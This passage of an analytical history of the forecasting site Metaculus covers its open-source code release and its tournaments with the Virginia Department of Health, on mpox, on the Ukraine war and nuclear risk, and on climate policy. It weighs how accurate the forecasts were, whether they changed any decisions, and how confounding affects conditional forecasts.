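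The company rewrote the site before releasing its code, although Dempsey had reported in her 2022 letter that her engineers had rewritten "nearly the entire" application. Chevalier explained in *Predictions as Public Works Project* that the code was old and that an open-source release and faster experiments required a fresh start. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the earlier rewrite was less thorough than Dempsey described, or left the old design largely in place. The company released the code on 7 October 2024, a week later than planned, and Sylvain (2024) announced it in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*. The licence lets anyone reuse the code, even commercially, if they keep the copyright notice.

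When Turan announced the plan, a commenter from QURI, a research group that builds forecasting tools, welcomed it but doubted that many people would run their own copy of such a large program. Four months after the release, Metaculus (2025) reported that a third of its code contributors came from outside the company and that a dozen organisations had copied the repository. Copying code takes a few seconds, so those organisations may not have been running their own sites. The outside contributions are better evidence that the release had worked.

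After publishing the code, the company still decided which changes to accept on the official site. Turan did relax the company's control over questions slightly. By February 2025 Metaculus hosted 40 "Communities", where volunteers could more easily create questions on subjects they chose, though most of these did not appear in the site's public listings.

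## Work with public agencies and research institutions

The 13 tournaments that Dempsey counted in 2022 offered $77,500 in prizes, an average of about $6,000 each. Of that total, $25,000 was for a biosecurity tournament with two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and Guarding Against Pandemics. Most people who forecast for the company's partners therefore earned little or nothing. For projects that needed confidentiality or written reasoning, Metaculus used its 30 or so Pro Forecasters, who normally had scores in the top 2% on the site and experience in several subjects.

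The new charter committed the company to informing the decisions of those who serve the public good, so how the partners used the forecasts matters as much as the forecasts' accuracy.

### Virginia's pandemic forecasts

The best-documented partnership began in April 2021, when Metaculus and the Virginia Department of Health, working with modellers at the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute, opened the Keep Virginia Safe Tournament. Department officials first described their priorities and what they were unsure about. Metaculus then proposed dozens of questions, the officials ranked and edited them, and Metaculus wrote the final versions. The tournament drew 14,937 forecasts from 224 people on 86 questions, such as when regulators would authorise a vaccine for children under 12.

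In its summary of the tournament, Metaculus compared the final forecasts with the outcomes:

| Type of question | Result |
|---|---|
| Quantities (30 resolved) | 19 medians within 10% of the true value, 27 within 50% |
| Dates (13 resolved) | 7 within a week, 9 within two weeks |
| Yes or no (7 resolved) | 5 on the right side of 50%, with an average Brier score of 0.15 |

Forecasters also judged their own uncertainty well, with their 50% ranges containing the true value 21 times out of 43. But a final forecast can come shortly before the outcome, when much of the answer is already known. The summary also did not compare the forecasts with a simple alternative such as extending the latest trend.

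A second tournament provided that comparison. It ran for 18 weeks during the first Omicron wave, from November 2021 to March 2022, and collected 8,355 forecasts from 129 people on 60 questions. The partners compared the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their past performance, with a combination of computer models collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The two had similar errors when predicting case numbers one to four weeks ahead, though Metaculus was slightly better at one week. Both underestimated the surge. Some questions made this worse by setting an upper limit that actual cases exceeded.

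The crowd did better on vaccination. Its forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual figure at least three weeks ahead, except for uptake among children aged 5 to 11 in the first round. At longer horizons, they were usually more accurate than a straight line drawn through recent data.

Forecasters correctly expected Virginia's cases to peak in mid-January 2022; the peak came on 13 January. But they had settled on mid-January before they knew much about Omicron, probably because cases had peaked in January the year before, so their success is less impressive than it looks. In the final round, they did not foresee the next wave and missed the date of the highest case count by 12 weeks.

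Forecasters also caught an error in official data. On 20 December 2021, the CDC estimated that Omicron had caused 73% of US infections in the week of 12–18 December. Many forecasters objected that the variant could not have spread that fast given its growth rate. The CDC later cut the estimate to 22.5%.

Dempsey wrote that the Omicron study showed the accuracy of Metaculus forecasts "in combination with computational models", but the researchers had compared the two and recommended combining them in future.

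### What Virginia did with the forecasts

Virginia's officials often saw the forecasts, which staff presented at planning meetings, in calls with outside partners and in public weekly reports, and shared with the governor at least once. Justin Crow, the department's main contact for the project, said in a statement published by Metaculus that the forecasters' work had left Virginia "better able to navigate" the Delta and Omicron waves, but he did not name a decision that the forecasts had changed.

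The Virginia Department of Health's *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) gives one concrete example of how the department used Metaculus forecasts, which was to anticipate how many virus samples the CDC would want for genetic sequencing in spring 2021. The department later used the university's models for this instead. Officials called the forecasts "incredibly valuable during times of high uncertainty", but the most consequential decision in their report, to pause building field hospitals in 2020, was based on the university's models and advice from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

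In Metaculus's second example, the state could track hospital beds as Omicron approached but knew little about staffing. Forecasts of travel nurses' pay gave it some information on staffing and, according to the company, contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility". This is a plausible use of a crowd, which can start forecasting a new question within days without anyone building a model. But Metaculus did not say what the state would have done without the forecasts, and it acknowledged that few questions "were linked directly to policy decisions". It made stronger links a goal of later tournaments, and the partners later ran a second Keep Virginia Safe tournament with $20,000 in prizes.

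Officials found some of the forecasts' probability curves difficult to explain to lay audiences, so staff simplified them. For example, they turned forecasts of the month in which cases would peak into a probability that "the worst was behind us". Old forecasts could distort that figure because they still gave some probability to several past months, when only one of them could have been the peak.

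### The mpox outbreak

When mpox, then called monkeypox, began to spread in Europe and North America in May 2022, Metaculus and Thomas McAndrew of Lehigh University posted questions about it within two weeks of the first reported case in London. In *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022*, a short article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, McAndrew, Majumder, Lover and colleagues (2022) reported 686 predictions from the first six days. They called such forecasts "a crucial health tool" for judging how far the disease might spread, a phrase that Dempsey repeated in her letter. The article showed that a crowd could produce forecasts quickly, but it could not establish their accuracy because most of the outcomes were still unknown.

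Many of the early forecasts were too low. The crowd gave a 23% chance to 2,000 or more cases in Europe by 1 July, and one forecaster later counted 5,762 cases as of that date. It gave a 33% chance to cases in at least 20 US states by 1 July, and 27 states had reported one by 28 June. The median forecast for the number of states had moved in the wrong direction during those first days, from 35 to 14.

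McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, later evaluated 1,275 forecasts by 442 people on six questions. For the five questions about numbers, they compared an equally weighted average of the forecasts with three simple models:

- a random walk, which expects the latest figure to persist;
- an autoregressive model, which the researchers used to represent a linear trend;
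- a doubling-time model, in which cases grow exponentially.

The crowd beat all three models at horizons of two to eight weeks, but the random walk beat it at one week. The researchers chose the models to represent simple ways people might reason, so the result does not show that the crowd would have beaten a serious epidemic model.

Part of the crowd's advantage may also have come from the website's design. Some questions used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so a curve that looked symmetrical gave substantial probability to very high numbers. Case counts did turn out high, which improved the crowd's scores, but forecasters may not have intended to give high numbers so much probability. The same wide curves also put probability on impossible outcomes, and Metaculus did not let anyone assign zero probability to a range. A week before the Canadian question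 resolved, the crowd gave about a 10% chance to a total of 38 cases or fewer, although Canada had already reported 260.

The sixth question asked whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency. The crowd's median started above 80% and fell to about 25% within days. The organization declared the emergency on 23 July. A week earlier, the equally weighted forecast was 40%, while the final community prediction in Metaculus' *Will WHO declare the spread of monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* (2022) was 60%. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, which probably explains much of the difference.

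Neither paper identifies a public health decision that used the forecasts. By 2024, McAndrew and colleagues thought human judgment could help in an outbreak "only after intense efforts" to fix problems like these. Dempsey co-authored both papers. The 2022 article disclosed her leadership and board roles at Metaculus. It called the company a public benefit corporation on 7 July, two months before she announced the conversion. Either the legal change came earlier than the announcement suggests, or the authors anticipated it.

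### The war in Ukraine

Metaculus' most visible success was forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the community prediction that Russia would invade in 2022 rose from 35% on 12 December 2021 to 52% on 18 January, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February, two days before the invasion began. The company opened a tournament on the war within 48 hours of the invasion, with $10,000 in prizes and questions on troop movements, casualties, sanctions and diplomacy.

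Dempsey had publicised the forecasts in the week before the invasion, when more than 900 people had taken part. She recommended the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by track record and then stood at 65%, as "hard to beat in terms of accuracy". The community median was 79%, so the weighting made the forecast worse on this question.

Forecasts of war rose more slowly on other platforms. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared several of them in *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) and noted that Manifold, a play-money market, was at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Metaculus also compared well with Good Judgment, which employs forecasters with excellent records, but the platforms had worded their questions differently.

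Forecasters were much less successful at predicting how the war would go. On its first day they gave Kyiv up to a 90% chance of falling by 1 April. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) recorded a drop in that figure from 69% on 28 February to 14% on 14 March. Kyiv did not fall. On 14 March forecasters still gave a 70% chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June, but it took only Kherson and Mariupol. These questions depended on one another, so the errors were closer to one large mistake about Ukrainian resistance than to several separate ones. Many commentators who had expected the invasion made the same mistake.

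### Pro Forecasters and nuclear risk

For its report on nuclear escalation, Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the company chose 13 Pro Forecasters. They worked in a private part of the site, explained their reasoning in comments and met twice on Zoom. On 24 March their median forecasts for the rest of 2022 were:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | 0.35% |
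| Russia detonates any nuclear weapon, including in a test | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% |
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 1% or less |
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 30% |

None of these events happened in 2022, but that is little evidence of whether the lowest probabilities were accurate. One year without a full-scale nuclear war hardly shows whether a forecast of 0.35% was better than one of 3.5%. The site also accepted nothing below 1% except on the question about full-scale war, so on the other questions forecasters could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. For a catastrophe, that difference might matter a great deal to a policymaker.

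Metaculus also used Pro Forecasters to study the risk of escalation between the United States and China, including from the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Most of the questions described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) have a five-year horizon, so it will take years to check most of the forecasts against outcomes.

Later in 2022, the company opened a public project with Peter Scoblic, a nuclear security expert at the think tank New America. Metaculus' *Red Lines in Ukraine* (2022) contains 21 questions meant to give early warning of Russian nuclear use. In one, casens (2022) asked when the United States would supply Ukraine with ATACMS, a long-range missile. The community's forecast, 9 November 2023, was 23 days too late.

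Scoblic's questions were about steps that might change the nuclear risk. Each suggested a second question about what would follow, such as how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if Washington sent the missiles. The answer would be more useful to a government than the delivery date, but it is also harder to interpret.

### Forecasts up to a century ahead

Metaculus's longest-range forecasts came from Forecasting Our World in Data, which covered subjects such as AI investment, life expectancy and carbon dioxide emissions one to 100 years ahead. Dempsey called it a "standout launch" but did not name anyone who had used the forecasts.

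By late 2026, only forecasts for about the first four years had come due, and success on those may not carry over to later years. World life expectancy changes slowly in most years, so repeating the latest figure usually gives a close forecast one year ahead. A useful test would measure how much more accurate the crowd is than this simple rule as the horizon grows.

### Conditional forecasts and climate policy

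A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming that another event does or does not happen. Metaculus usually asks for both forecasts at once. For example, forecasters might give a country a 57% chance of cutting its emissions by a tenth if it passes a carbon tax, and a 23% chance if it does not. When the country decides, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the option it rejected and later scores the other.

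Dempsey promoted this method for a climate tournament with FAS, arguing in an interview about it that the method would make the value of policies "unmistakably clear". In the example, the tax's effect could be much smaller than the apparent 34 percentage points, even if both forecasts are perfectly accurate.

The problem is confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the policy and the outcome. In this invented case the third factor is the government's commitment to climate policy, and forecasters think a committed and an uncommitted government equally likely:

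| Government | Chance it passes the tax | Chance emissions fall with the tax | Chance emissions fall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Uncommitted | 20% | 25% | 15% |

Under either government, the tax raises the chance of success by only 10 points. But if the tax passes, the government is 80% likely to be committed, and a committed government will probably cut emissions in other ways too. The forecast with the tax is therefore 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25%, or 57%. Without the tax it is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 15%, or 23%. Of the 34-point gap, 24 points come from the higher chance that the government is committed.

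The later Metaculus team gave its own warning about confounding. It was right, and Dempsey was too confident. Forecasters can reduce the problem by answering separately for each kind of government, but only if they know which third factors matter. The tournament's design could help a policymaker see what forecasters expected after a law passed, but could not by itself show what the law would cause.

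The missile question has the same weakness, possibly in the opposite direction. Washington was more likely to send ATACMS if it thought Russia would not respond with nuclear weapons. The forecast if the missiles were sent could therefore be lower than the forecast if they were not, even if sending them raised the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that former secretary of state Antony Blinken acknowledged that fear of escalation was part of why the US was reluctant to supply long-range weapons.

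In Metaculus' *Depending on the US supplying Ukraine with an ATACMS*, 68 people forecast whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon before 2024, both if the United States supplied the missiles and if it did not. The United States sent the missiles and Russia used no nuclear weapon, so the first question resolved No and Metaculus annulled the second. Metaculus therefore could not score the difference between the two forecasts, which was the part that mattered for policy.

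Officials act on conditional probabilities. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment says the resulting fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The estimate came from the government's own analysts, so it shows that the most senior officials want such numbers, but not that they would accept them from a public website.

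### Do the forecasts improve decisions?

In *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting*, the experienced forecaster Eli Lifland complained of small crowds and weak links to decisions. Most questions in Virginia's first tournament drew well over 100 forecasts, which partly answers the complaint about small crowds, though many of the forecasts were updates by the same people. In its own account of the project, Metaculus largely agrees with Lifland about the weak links to decisions.

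An accurate forecast can still have no practical value if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a hospital can hire extra nurses for $1 million and would lose $2.5 million in a surge without them. Hiring makes sense if the chance of a surge is above 40%. If managers already believe it is 60%, a forecast of 75% doesn't change their decision. A well-founded forecast of 30% would lead them not to hire, which would save $250,000 on average. An agency could check whether a forecast changed its decision by writing down its plan before seeing the forecast and then recording any change. Neither Virginia's report nor Metaculus's summary describes anyone doing this.

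By 2026 critics were arguing that funders should stop paying for forecasting altogether. The lack of documented decisions influenced by forecasts supports their argument, particularly after several years of large grants. But agencies seldom record why they changed their minds, and a forecast that helps staff prepare for a surge may not appear in any policy document. The Virginia sequencing estimate was useful, though minor. Stopping all funding would also end the projects that could measure the effect of forecasts properly, so the evidence better supports paying for forecasts only when a named official has a decision to make and agrees to report what happened.

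The CDC used Metaculus estimates in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season, which it published to help the country prepare. This is stronger evidence of demand for forecasting than a testimonial, because the agency had its own modellers and chose to use crowd forecasts as well. The outlook alone does not show whether any hospital or health department planned differently because of those estimates.
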